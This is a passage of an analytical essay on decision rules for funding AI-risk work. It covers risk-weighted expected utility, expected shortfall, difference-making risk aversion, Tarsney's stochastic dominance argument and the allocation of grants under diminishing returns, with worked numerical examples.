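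The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory changes how much the probabilities count but not how bad each harm is. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. Expected utility favours the gamble by 50 to 49, but Pettigrew thinks it quite rational to prefer the 49.

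In Buchak's theory, a function r describes a person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and the weight of an outcome x is

r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x).

The value of an option is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its weight. If r(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities. A risk-averse person has a function that curves upwards, such as r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of saving 100 species worth only as much as saving 25 for certain.

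With r(p) = p², the outcomes in the standard example have these weights:

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of this or better | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.0999 | 0.9999 | 0.1898 |
| Worst-case failure | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The worst-case failure gets twice the weight of its probability. Prevention scores about 2.0, ordinary softening 0.004 and worst-case work 10. These are all about twice the expected values, so the grants stay in the same order and the ratios between their scores hardly change. An ordinary failure gets nearly the same boost as a worst-case one because there is a 90% chance of no failure at all, which puts ordinary failure among the worst outcomes too.

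A funder who adopts Buchak's theory in order to take s-risks more seriously may find that it changes little. If r(p) = p^k, a very improbable worst case gets a weight of at most about k times its probability. A function that rises more steeply near 1 has a much larger effect. If r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), the worst 1 in 10,000 futures get a weight of 1 in 100, and worst-case work is about 41,000 times as good as ordinary softening.

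Conditional value at risk, which banks call expected shortfall, is the average harm in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A funder who chooses 1% tries to lower the average harm in the worst 1% of outcomes and ignores the rest. The table shows how much each grant lowers this average for different fractions.

| Worst fraction | Prevention | Ordinary softening | Worst-case work |
|---|---|---|---|
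| All futures | 1.0 | 0.002 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a rule counts only the worst 1 in 10,000 futures, ordinary softening is worthless because all of those futures contain worst-case failures. If it counts only the worst 1 in 20,000, every grant is worthless, because even after worst-case work 95 futures in a million contain a worst-case failure, and so the worst 50 are as bad as before. A funder who cares only about the very worst futures can therefore end up with no reason to make them rarer. Buchak's theory avoids this because it requires r to rise everywhere, which gives every improvement some value.

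### An argument for preferring extinction

Outcome risk aversion can also count against preventing human extinction. Pettigrew challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make the lives in it go well. In Pettigrew's model, a donor can do nothing, fund a charity that makes extinction less likely, or fund one that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

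| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Preventing extinction has the highest expected value, a gain of about a billion happy years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With an r(p) of p^1.5, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. A longer future is then a bad gamble, so hastening extinction ranks first, doing nothing second and preventing extinction last. Pettigrew calls this degree of risk aversion moderate.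 With it, the birdwatcher would accept about 35 species for certain in place of the even chance of 100.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, the leader of a group of eight roped climbers has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would continue and three would turn back, although they all agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each result would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who might expose others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so anyone choosing on their behalf should be cautious.

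He does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the premises must be wrong, but he remains agnostic. The result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other inputs. At a k of 1.5, it reverses if the happy future is more than 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad, for example because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. It also reverses fairly easily at that k if both charities spend part of their money on improving any long future.

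Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a donor who fears a miserable future should work directly on what might cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to make a miserable future less likely by making a decent future more likely than by making extinction equally more likely. In Pettigrew's model, the charity that hastens extinction reduces the probability of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion, which would not be hard to match through direct work. They add that people would be unlikely to end humanity voluntarily, and that violent means of ending it, such as war or reckless AI development, could make a miserable future more likely.

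This reply seems decisive for a funder who can support work on worst-case outcomes. Such a funder can remain risk-averse and treat that as a reason to make grants that reduce the chance of those outcomes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that donors should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They argue that the climbing leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger they have not agreed to. Future people raise a further problem, because a choice can affect who exists and how cautious they are. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who would face an even chance of great happiness or great misery and would grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would be sure of a merely satisfied life and would grow up to love risk. Each child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other, so the couple chooses wrongly by the standards of whichever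 child they have. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also objects to the claim that respect for future people's attitudes requires caution on their behalf.

### How much danger growth can justify

Economists have studied a related choice, in which the gamble is AI development itself. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can use an AI which makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Suppose consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year brings a chance δ of extinction. If the society stops after T years, its expected welfare is

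e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = e^(gT),

where c is consumption compared with today's and u is the utility of being alive at that level. It should continue as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money.

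Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so the society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the society accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With more sharply curved utility, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, it should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4.4%. The two functions give the same value of life today and differ only in how fast extra consumption loses its value.

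The upper limit matters even more if AI could make people almost infinitely rich. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. The second function never exceeds 7, and its value today is 6, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Here, a limit on utility makes a society more cautious because it limits the value of the reward.

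Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way extra consumption does, so medical progress is a stronger reason to accept danger than greater wealth is. If AI doubled life expectancy and changed nothing else, people who valued every year of their own lives equally would accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately. An extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth without AI and the option to pause development, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

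The worst outcome in Jones's model is extinction, with a utility of zero. An s-risk would have a utility far below zero, and even a small chance of one can change how much risk is worth accepting. If one AI failure in a thousand has a utility of −7,000 and the rest are extinctions, the average failure has a utility of −7. With the second function, the greatest risk worth accepting for infinite wealth then falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14.

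Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention, provided the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This case for prevention does not depend on tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes, but it does not show how to divide the money between prevention and worst-case work.

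### Giving extra weight to achieving nothing

Difference-making risk aversion starts from the harm that a grant averts rather than the harm that remains in the world. A funder can apply Buchak's formula to that quantity, so that the worst result is to have achieved nothing. With r(p) = p², and assuming that no grant ever backfires, the scores are:

| Grant | Chance of averting harm | Harm averted | Score |
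|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softening | 9.99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Worst-case work | 5 in a million | 999,999 | 0.000025 |
| Prevention | 999 in a million | 1 | 0.000002 in total |
| | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | |

Squaring a probability of 5 in a million makes it 200,000 times smaller, while squaring one of about 10% makes it only ten times smaller. Ordinary softening therefore scores eight times as high as worst-case work and about a hundred times as high as prevention. This order depends on how risk-averse the funder is. With r(p) = p^k, worst-case work ranks first until k reaches about 1.8.

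The possibility of backfire matters much more. If worst-case work had a 1 in a million chance of causing a worst-case failure, its expected value would fall only from 5 to 4, but its difference-making score would fall to about −2, because causing harm is now the worst result and counts double. Even a 1 in 80 billion chance would cancel the whole score of 0.000025. Hardly anyone could rule out a chance that small, so for a funder with these preferences, worst-case work is probably worse than doing nothing.

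### Rethink Priorities' comparison

Laura Duffy compared these rules on more realistic cases in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). She modelled several kinds of grant, including conservative and risky projects to reduce existential risk, campaigns against battery cages for hens, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The risky projects have a higher expected value than the conservative ones but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She assumed that the benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

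Duffy applied Buchak's theory to the state of the world and, in a version she developed with Hayley Clatterbuck, to the difference a grant makes. Another model, weighted linear utility, gives bad results extra weight in proportion to how bad they are. In a further model, a grant counts as making a difference even if it only lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Because nobody knows how much a grant lowers that probability, she added ambiguity aversion, which gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates.

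The table shows some results at moderate risk aversion. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and a negative score means the grant is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Grant | Expected value | Buchak, state of the world | Same, with high ambiguity aversion | Buchak, difference made | Change in probability, with high ambiguity aversion |
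|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long effects | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, long effects | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky project, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with long effects is the best grant for a donor who is risk-averse about outcomes, and the worst for one who is risk-averse about the difference they make. This does not require much risk aversion. Suppose a donor would gamble on saving 1,000 people, instead of saving 10 for certain, only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success, when maximizing expected value would require just 1%. Under the difference-making version of Buchak's theory, this donor should not fund any of the existential-risk projects.

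If the donor's risk function is p^k, the 3% threshold corresponds to a k of only about 1.3. In the standard example, worst-case work would still rank first at that level. Some projects in Duffy's table must score below zero because they could backfire, since a project that could only help or do nothing would never have a negative score. This makes the conservative projects the most useful part of the comparison for a funder. They keep high scores under strong ambiguity aversion because they are unlikely to do harm, although they also fail if the only thing that counts is actually averting a catastrophe.

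What counts as a difference therefore matters as much as the degree of risk aversion. In the standard example, a funder who trusts the estimates and values a lower probability of failure for its own sake can regard worst-case work as certain to reduce that probability by 5 in a million. The low chance of preventing an actual failure then no longer counts against the work, and the grants again rank by expected value.

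Difference-making risk aversion also affects choices within ordinary charity. Duffy's model includes a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success. The campaign has roughly the same expected value as bed nets, but low to moderate risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half.

Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and the model of existential risk is simple and leaves out s-risks. It also ignores diminishing returns, so it applies only to small donations. Rethink Priorities has since decided to calculate risk-weighted and weighted linear utility alongside expected value in its work, partly to find options that do well under several rules. It does not consider the arguments for any one theory decisive.

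### Whether benevolence allows it

People who want to do the most good often explain a preference for safer grants as ordinary prudence. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that aversion to risk in one's own impact conflicts with pure benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. Their first argument uses a coin toss. Here it is with the amounts converted into harm:

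| Harm in the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 30 |
| Option A | 10 | 20 |
| Option B | 20 | 9 |

Option A averts 10 units of harm whichever way the coin lands, while option B averts either nothing or 21 units. With r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores 5.25, so a difference-making donor picks A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20 units of harm, whereas B leaves an even chance of 9 or 20. B stochastically dominates A, so nobody who cared only about the state of the world would choose A.

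The second argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, say the equivalent of 0.1 lives, or a risky project, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked, so that if both donors choose them, exactly one succeeds. A donor who is averse to risk in their own impact prefers the safe project. If both choose it, together they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives, whereas the two risky projects would have saved four for certain.

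AI funders could face the same choice. Suppose one of two rival AI designs will come into use, nobody knows which, and each needs its own safeguard. If two funders each pay for a different safeguard, together they will certainly cover the right design, but each has only an even chance of having helped. If both dislike the risk of not helping enough, they will pay for something less effective instead.

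Greaves and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to people who assign the same probabilities and maximise the expected value of the same utility function. It can happen to people who dislike ambiguity in their own impact. In a similar example, two people bet on opposite colours, and each winning bet saves lives. They can bet on an urn with known proportions of red and black balls or on one with unknown proportions, where a winning bet saves slightly more lives. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one bet is sure to win. But each person prefers the urn with known proportions, so together they save fewer lives.

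As Greaves and colleagues acknowledge, these arguments show only that the preferences are not purely benevolent. Something else might still justify them, such as a donor's wish for a more meaningful life. That wish is understandable, but a foundation with a duty to reduce harm would have trouble offering it as a reason.

A better defence is that people usually know more about what a grant will change than about how much good and bad the world contains. Someone who can't estimate the total might reasonably look for grants that will probably help and probably not backfire. On this defence, difference-making risk aversion is a rule of thumb for achieving good outcomes, and a funder can drop it when it leads to a dominated choice. It doesn't in the standard example, where ordinary softening makes it more likely that harm stays below 1 unit and worst-case work makes it less likely that harm reaches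 a million, so neither grant dominates.

Another defence is that the waste matters whoever causes it. If humanity spent all its spare resources trying to prevent an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, many people would regard that as a tragedy in itself, even if the gamble had been a good one. Buchak, in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, also argues that aversion to risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide money among charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

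If the waste matters for everyone, though, what counts is the difference people make together. Greaves and colleagues note that a group averse to risk in its joint impact avoids Rio and Renzo's problem, but they ask why the group should stop at any particular set of people. The size of the group can decide the result. In the standard example, one worst-case grant scores an eighth as much as one grant for ordinary softening. Twenty worst-case grants would remove the whole 1 in 10,000 risk and score 0.01 together, while twenty softening grants would cut the harm of ordinary failures by 40% and score 0.004. The same rule would therefore favour worst-case grants for a foundation that pays for all twenty and softening grants for a donor who pays for one.

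## How uncertainty about the rest of the world changes the comparison

Funders with different attitudes to risk have so far chosen different grants. Even a strict utilitarian seems free to adopt any of those attitudes, since utility need not be proportional to welfare.

In practice, much of this freedom may disappear. A funder doesn't know how much happiness and suffering the world already contains, and can't affect most of it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) shows that once a funder adds this background uncertainty to each option, the option with the higher expected value often stochastically dominates the other. This means it has a better chance of reaching every level of total value, so every rule that respects dominance must rank it higher.

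### How a long shot comes to dominate

Suppose a safe grant does 1 unit of good for certain, while a long shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 2,000 units and otherwise does nothing. The long shot has an expected value of 2 units. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the safe grant is more likely to do at least 1 unit of good and only the long shot can do 2,000. A cautious funder can reasonably choose the safe grant.

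The total value is now an unknown background value plus whatever the chosen option adds. For any given target, the safe grant makes the difference only if the background falls short by no more than 1 unit. The long shot can make up a shortfall of up to 2,000 units, but works only one time in 1,000. If the background is so spread out that every shortfall up to 2,000 units is about equally likely, the long shot makes the difference about twice as often, because it covers a range 2,000 times as wide and works a thousandth of the time. If this is true for every target, the long shot dominates.

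A funder's attitude to risk then no longer matters, because the long shot is more likely to reach every level of total value. Any utility function that rises with total value is a sum of many small rewards, one for reaching each level. A cautious funder puts larger rewards on the low levels than a bold funder does, but both get higher expected utility from the long shot.

### A case with numbers

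How spread out the background must be depends on its shape. A Laplace distribution looks like two exponential curves placed back to back, with a density of e^(−d/s) / (2s) at a distance d from the centre, where the scale s measures the spread. The table shows how much each grant raises the chance of reaching each of three targets, in chances per million, when the background is centred on zero.

| Target | Safe grant, scale 2,000 | Long shot, scale 2,000 | Safe grant, scale 500 | Long shot, scale 500 |
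|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 152 | 192 | 135 | 66 |
| 0 | 250 | 316 | 999 | 491 |
| 3,000 | 56 | 192 | 2 | 66 |

The long shot is better for all three targets when the scale is 2,000. When the scale is 500, it is better only for the high target, so it doesn't dominate.

To check every target, it is enough to compare the grants in the two tails. For targets at or below zero, the long shot is at least as good if

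0.001 × (1 − e^(−2000/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s),

and for targets of 2,000 or more, if

0.001 × (e^(2000/s) − 1) ≥ e^(1/s) − 1.

With a scale of 2,000, the two sides are 0.00063 and 0.00050 in the lower tail, and 0.00172 and 0.00050 in the upper tail, so the long shot passes both tests. With a scale of 500, it fails in the lower tail (0.00098 against 0.00200) but easily passes in the upper one (0.054 against 0.002). The lower tail is the harder test because backgrounds far below a low target are much rarer than backgrounds just below it, so the long shot's full 2,000 units are seldom needed to reach the target. If the long shot passes in the lower tail, it also passes for every higher target. Dominance begins at a scale of about 1,255.

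A larger prize would help only up to a point. In the lower-tail test, the left side can never exceed 0.001, the probability of success, and the right side is roughly 1/s, so the scale s must be above about 1,000 even if the prize is infinite. As a rule of thumb, the spread of the background must exceed the sure benefit divided by the long shot's probability.

The result also applies to harms. Suppose a funder can either accept 1 unit of harm for certain or face a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 units. The sure harm has the better expected value. The same two inequalities decide whether it dominates, but the one that is harder to satisfy is now in the upper tail, among worlds that are already going well. If the background scale is 2,000, everyone who respects dominance should accept the sure harm, but if it is 500, a funder may take the gamble.

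### The conditions of the theorem

Tarsney's general result requires the background value to be independent of which option the funder chooses and of how well that option turns out. It also requires the value of the option and the value of the background to add up to the total. Finally, the tails of the background distribution must not shrink too fast. If β is the density and β′ its slope, some number r must satisfy

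|β′(x)| / β(x) ≤ r for every x.

The Laplace distribution meets this condition because the ratio is 1/s everywhere except at the peak, but a normal distribution doesn't, because the ratio keeps growing farther from the peak. With a normal background, the safe grant would have the better chance of reaching some extremely low target, however wide the distribution was.

Under these conditions, Tarsney proves that one option dominates another if

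upside / downside > the largest ratio between β at two points within the range of possible payoffs.

The upside and downside come from comparing the options' chances of doing at least x units of good, for every x. In the example, the long shot's advantage adds up to 1.999 over the values of x where it is ahead, and the safe grant's adds up to 0.999 where it is ahead, a ratio of about 2. Stretching the background brings the right side of the inequality closer to 1, so any option with a higher expected value will dominate if the background is wide enough. The theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and in the example it guarantees dominance only at scales of about 2,900 or more.

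A second theorem shows that, for any given background, there is some probability below which no prize, however large, can make an option dominate unless it would dominate without the prize. Tarsney gives an example with a fairly narrow Laplace background, which has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. One gamble has a 50% chance of causing a death and a probability p of saving two lives. It has positive expected value if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.252. If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive when p is above 0.00025, but dominance requires a p of about 0.003, twelve times as much. Dominance therefore gives almost the same results as expected value for ordinary gambles, but it leaves much more room to turn down long shots with positive expected value.

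### Worst-case AI work

In the standard example, the funder's choice is between changes to an uncertain future rather than between a sure benefit and a gamble, but the same method works. With a Laplace background, worst-case work dominates ordinary softening once the scale exceeds the expected harm that softening averts, divided by the cut that worst-case work makes in the probability of a worst-case failure:

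0.002 / 0.000005 = 400 units.

Worst-case work dominates prevention at a scale of about 250. The scales at which it dominates the other two grants are almost exactly the caps on harm at which it overtook them under bounded utility.

A background scale of 400 is small compared with Tarsney's conservative 2019 estimate, which was that uncertainty about the total value in the universe spans at least the value of a billion happy lives. That is about 7,000 units if a life lasts 70 years, a year of misery is as bad as a year of happiness is good, and one unit is the harm from an ordinary failure that causes 10 million person-years of misery.

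Several of the earlier verdicts therefore change. A funder who capped harm at 300 chose ordinary softening, but must now choose worst-case work if the cap applies to all harm in the world, including the background. Worst-case work must also rank higher under Buchak's theory and tail discounting. It ranks higher even under quantile discounting, because with a wide enough background it is better at every position in the distribution, not just at 5 in a million.

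The argument applies to people who care about how the world as a whole turns out. Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make can still favour ordinary softening, because they consider only what the grant changes and their preferences can violate dominance. Someone who caps the harm from AI separately from everything else can also favour it.

The result also depends on the funder's probabilities. With a background scale of 7,000, worst-case work dominates ordinary softening only if the probability of a worst-case failure is above about 1 in 175,000, but it has the higher expected value down to about 1 in 25 million. Between those two figures, a funder with this background may still reject worst-case work.

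### The long shots that escape

Tarsney has since raised his estimate of the background spread by including animals. Past mammals and other vertebrates probably number more than 10²¹, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. He thinks the spread is at least the value of about 10¹⁴ human lives, even if an animal counts for far less than a human. A long shot with a chance of success above roughly 1 in 10¹⁴ can then dominate saving one life for certain.

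Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through the best public health programmes. Spent on reducing the risk of human extinction, the same money might have between a 1 in 10¹⁵ and a 4 in 10¹² chance of securing an astronomically valuable future. The threshold falls between these estimates. Tarsney thinks the long shot probably dominates, since even a 1% chance that the optimistic estimate is right would be enough. These estimates cover only extinction, and no comparable figures exist for grants to prevent s-risks.

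More remote possibilities stay below the threshold. For example, anyone might be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could end humanity. Maximizing expected value might require them to wear full protective equipment every day. Tarsney thinks this would reduce the risk too little, relative to the burden, for dominance to require it, so people may decline.

Pascal's mugger is a less comfortable case. With one happy day at stake and a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger keeps his word, dominance requires Pascal to pay if his background uncertainty spans more than 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 400 billion lifetimes. If he cares equally about everyone's happiness, he may keep his wallet if the spread is a billion lives, but he must hand it over if the spread is 10¹⁴, unless he finds another reason to doubt the offer. But if Pascal's confidence in the promise is below the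 threshold set by his background uncertainty, the mugger can't get around that threshold by promising more.

Tarsney accepts that dominance may require taking some gambles that look absurd. He argues that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities, so we should revise our view of those gambles rather than reject the principle.

### When the background depends on the same facts

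Independence is the condition most likely to fail for AI. If digital minds can suffer, work on the worst AI outcomes may prevent far more harm, and distant civilisations may also contain far more suffering. The grant would then do most of its good in worlds that already contain a lot of suffering.

A long shot can lose its dominance, with no change in any expected value, if its success depends on the background value. Suppose the long shot in the first example can succeed only when the background value is below zero, with a probability of 2 in 1,000 in those worlds and 1 in 1,000 overall. It can then never lift the total above 2,000, whereas the safe grant slightly raises the chance of reaching every target above 2,000. The long shot therefore no longer dominates, even with a background scale of 2,000.

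A funder can deal with this by counting the connected part of the background as part of each grant's outcome and only the rest as background. But the remaining background must then be wide compared with both the connected part and the grants. Nobody has worked out how much independent uncertainty would remain for grants on AI suffering.

### How wide the background is

Someone who cares only about their own country, or only about people alive today, has much less background uncertainty. Tarsney replies that even these people are usually far more uncertain about the total they care about than about the effects of an ordinary choice. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but less so for work on worst-case outcomes, where the probabilities are small and the background uncertainty has to be much greater.

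The shape of the tails is easier to defend. If they shrank too fast, a person would have to be confident that the universe contains, for example, between 18 and 19 trillion units of suffering rather than between 19 and 20 trillion, and more confident still at higher totals. Nobody has evidence for such fine distinctions. Uncertainty about the right distribution also supports heavy tails, because a mixture of distributions takes on the heaviest tail among them, even if that distribution is unlikely to be correct.

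Tarsney also points to the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. Cosmologists have proposed a prior in which the probability density of a volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), which gives a very heavy tail. But the universe may be infinite, and then its total value may not be a finite number that a grant can increase. Tarsney leaves this problem largely open and replies that infinite worlds are at least as serious a problem for expected value.

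### Whether value adds up across the universe

Dominance depends only on how outcomes rank, so the argument still applies if units of welfare don't all matter equally, for example if extra suffering matters less as the total grows. It can also apply to someone who gives weight to keeping promises or to their own family, as long as those considerations add to the value of the rest of the world and don't far outweigh it.

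Other views do avoid the argument. If average welfare matters, rather than total welfare, the value of helping someone here depends on how many others exist, so a grant doesn't add a fixed amount to the total value. Russell's suggestion to cap suffering here and suffering far away separately also avoids it, because a capped background can't have the long tails the theorem requires.

A funder who counts only suffering can resist the dominance argument for a different reason. Tarsney assumes that the average life in the universe could be either good or bad, which gives the distribution of background value two tails. Total suffering can't be less than zero, so for this funder the upper tail ends at a world without suffering. In a choice between a sure harm and a gamble, only the gamble can then lead to the very lowest totals of suffering, so the sure harm can't strictly dominate. But to prefer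 the gamble for this reason, the funder would have to care almost exclusively about worlds with nearly the least possible suffering.

### Caring about worlds nobody can affect

Tarsney uses a story to explain why a funder's duty could depend on how many beings live in distant galaxies, which seems strange. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can have 100 more years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will then add a random number of happy or unhappy years, typically many thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of getting at least 100, or at least any other number, so he should clearly take the gamble. Tarsney argues that a utilitarian is in the same position, except that the years belong to other people.

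Someone who still thinks the distant galaxies should make no difference has to accept fanaticism. With a wide enough background, the option with the higher expected value dominates, so if the background is irrelevant, that option must also be better without it, however small the probability involved. Tarsney avoids this by accepting that a long shot can be optional in an otherwise empty universe but required in ours. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) takes the opposite side. It defends the argument that events in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect our choices, and responds to objections from Russell and Goodsell.

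Tarsney's 2019 paper goes further and proposes that an option is rational whenever no other option dominates it. Under this theory, someone with no background uncertainty could rationally choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely, but accepts dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Background uncertainty can produce such cases. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the expected total is undefined for every grant, but one grant can still dominate another.

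## Turning a heavy tail into a division of effort

A decision rule can rank grants only after the funder has estimated what each one would achieve. In the standard example, these estimates are the 1%, 2% and 5% cuts, which can't be worked out from the tail share. A high tail share shows where the harm is, but not whether money can reduce it there, and some arguments for worst-case work don't address that question.

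### What the next million achieves

Suppose total expected harm is 100 units, and the worst tail accounts for 90. A funder can spend $1 million on worst-case work or on broad work, which affects many kinds of outcome, for example by improving cooperation between governments. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the broad work doesn't reduce harm in the worst tail.

| | Expected harm | Harm averted by worst-case work | Harm averted by broad work |
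|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tail | 90 | 0.1% × 90 = 0.09 | 0 |
| All other outcomes | 10 | 0 | 1.2% × 10 = 0.12 |

Broad work wins, because it moves the other outcomes twelve times as easily and the tail contains only nine times as much harm. In general, the harm that a grant averts is

Σ Eᵢ × rᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the expected harm from outcome i and rᵢ is the fraction of it that the grant removes. The tail share depends only on the E's. If it is s, work on the other outcomes is better when it moves them more than s/(1 − s) times as easily.

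That threshold is 9 when the tail share is 90%, but about 1,000 when it is 99.9%, as in the standard example. No work on ordinary failures could reach the threshold in that example, because removing all the harm they cause would avert 0.0999 units, while a single worst-case grant averts 5.

Baumann argues in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* that there is as much reason to focus on tractable scenarios as on those with a lot of suffering. These can be different scenarios, since some may contain so much suffering precisely because it is hard to prevent. Baumann accepts that adding up a grant's effects over every scenario is often infeasible, so a rule of thumb like "focus on the worst cases" can still be useful.

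### Diminishing returns

Each extra million in an area usually achieves less than the one before, because funders take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, builds on an earlier argument that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Suppose an area has already received c million dollars, and money spent there now averts m units of harm per million. A simple logarithmic formula for the harm averted by a further x million is

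m × c × ln(1 + x/c),

which means that returns fall to m / (1 + x/c) per million.

The best plan is to fund the better area until its returns fall to the level of the other, and then divide the rest so that the two stay equal. A mix is therefore best once the budget exceeds

c × (m₁/m₂ − 1),

where m₁ and m₂ are the starting returns of the better and the worse area, and c is what the better one has already received. If both areas in the table have received $6 million, the first $2 million should go to broad work. A funder with $16 million should spend $10 million on broad work and $6 million on worst-case work, which averts 15% more harm than broad work alone.

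As the budget grows, this split approaches 4 to 3, the ratio of the starting returns. It would approach 9 to 1, the ratio of the harms, only if spending could shift both parts of the distribution equally easily.

The same formula gives a more lopsided answer in the standard example. If each of the three areas has already received two grants' worth of money and the funder can pay for twenty more grants, the best plan is 18 for worst-case work, two for prevention and none for ordinary softening. This plan averts only 2% more harm than spending everything on worst-case work. An equal three-way split would avert 28% less than the best plan. A donor too small to affect returns should give everything to whichever area is currently best.

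The grants also affect each other's value. If prevention halved the probability of every failure, each worst-case grant would avert 2.5 units instead of 5. Costs can interact too. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026), a paper on reducing either the probability of a loss or its size, gives the example of flood protection, where the two kinds of work may compete for the same contractors or share design costs in a single retrofit. AI safety funders would face the same competition if prevention and worst-case work needed the same few researchers.

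The paper also shows that under some measures of risk, it is never best to split money between preventing failures and making them milder. One such measure is value at risk, the smallest loss that has no more than a chosen probability of being exceeded. Suppose that probability is 5% and the chance of a failure is 10%. Cutting the chance to 5% brings value at risk to zero, so any money spent on making failures milder is wasted. A smaller cut leaves value at risk unchanged, so if the budget can't bring the chance down to 5%, all the money should go to making failures milder.

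### How varied the worst 1% could be

A funder who wants to focus on the worst outcomes still has to decide how narrow that focus should be. Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that even a very heavy tail is compatible with a broad approach.

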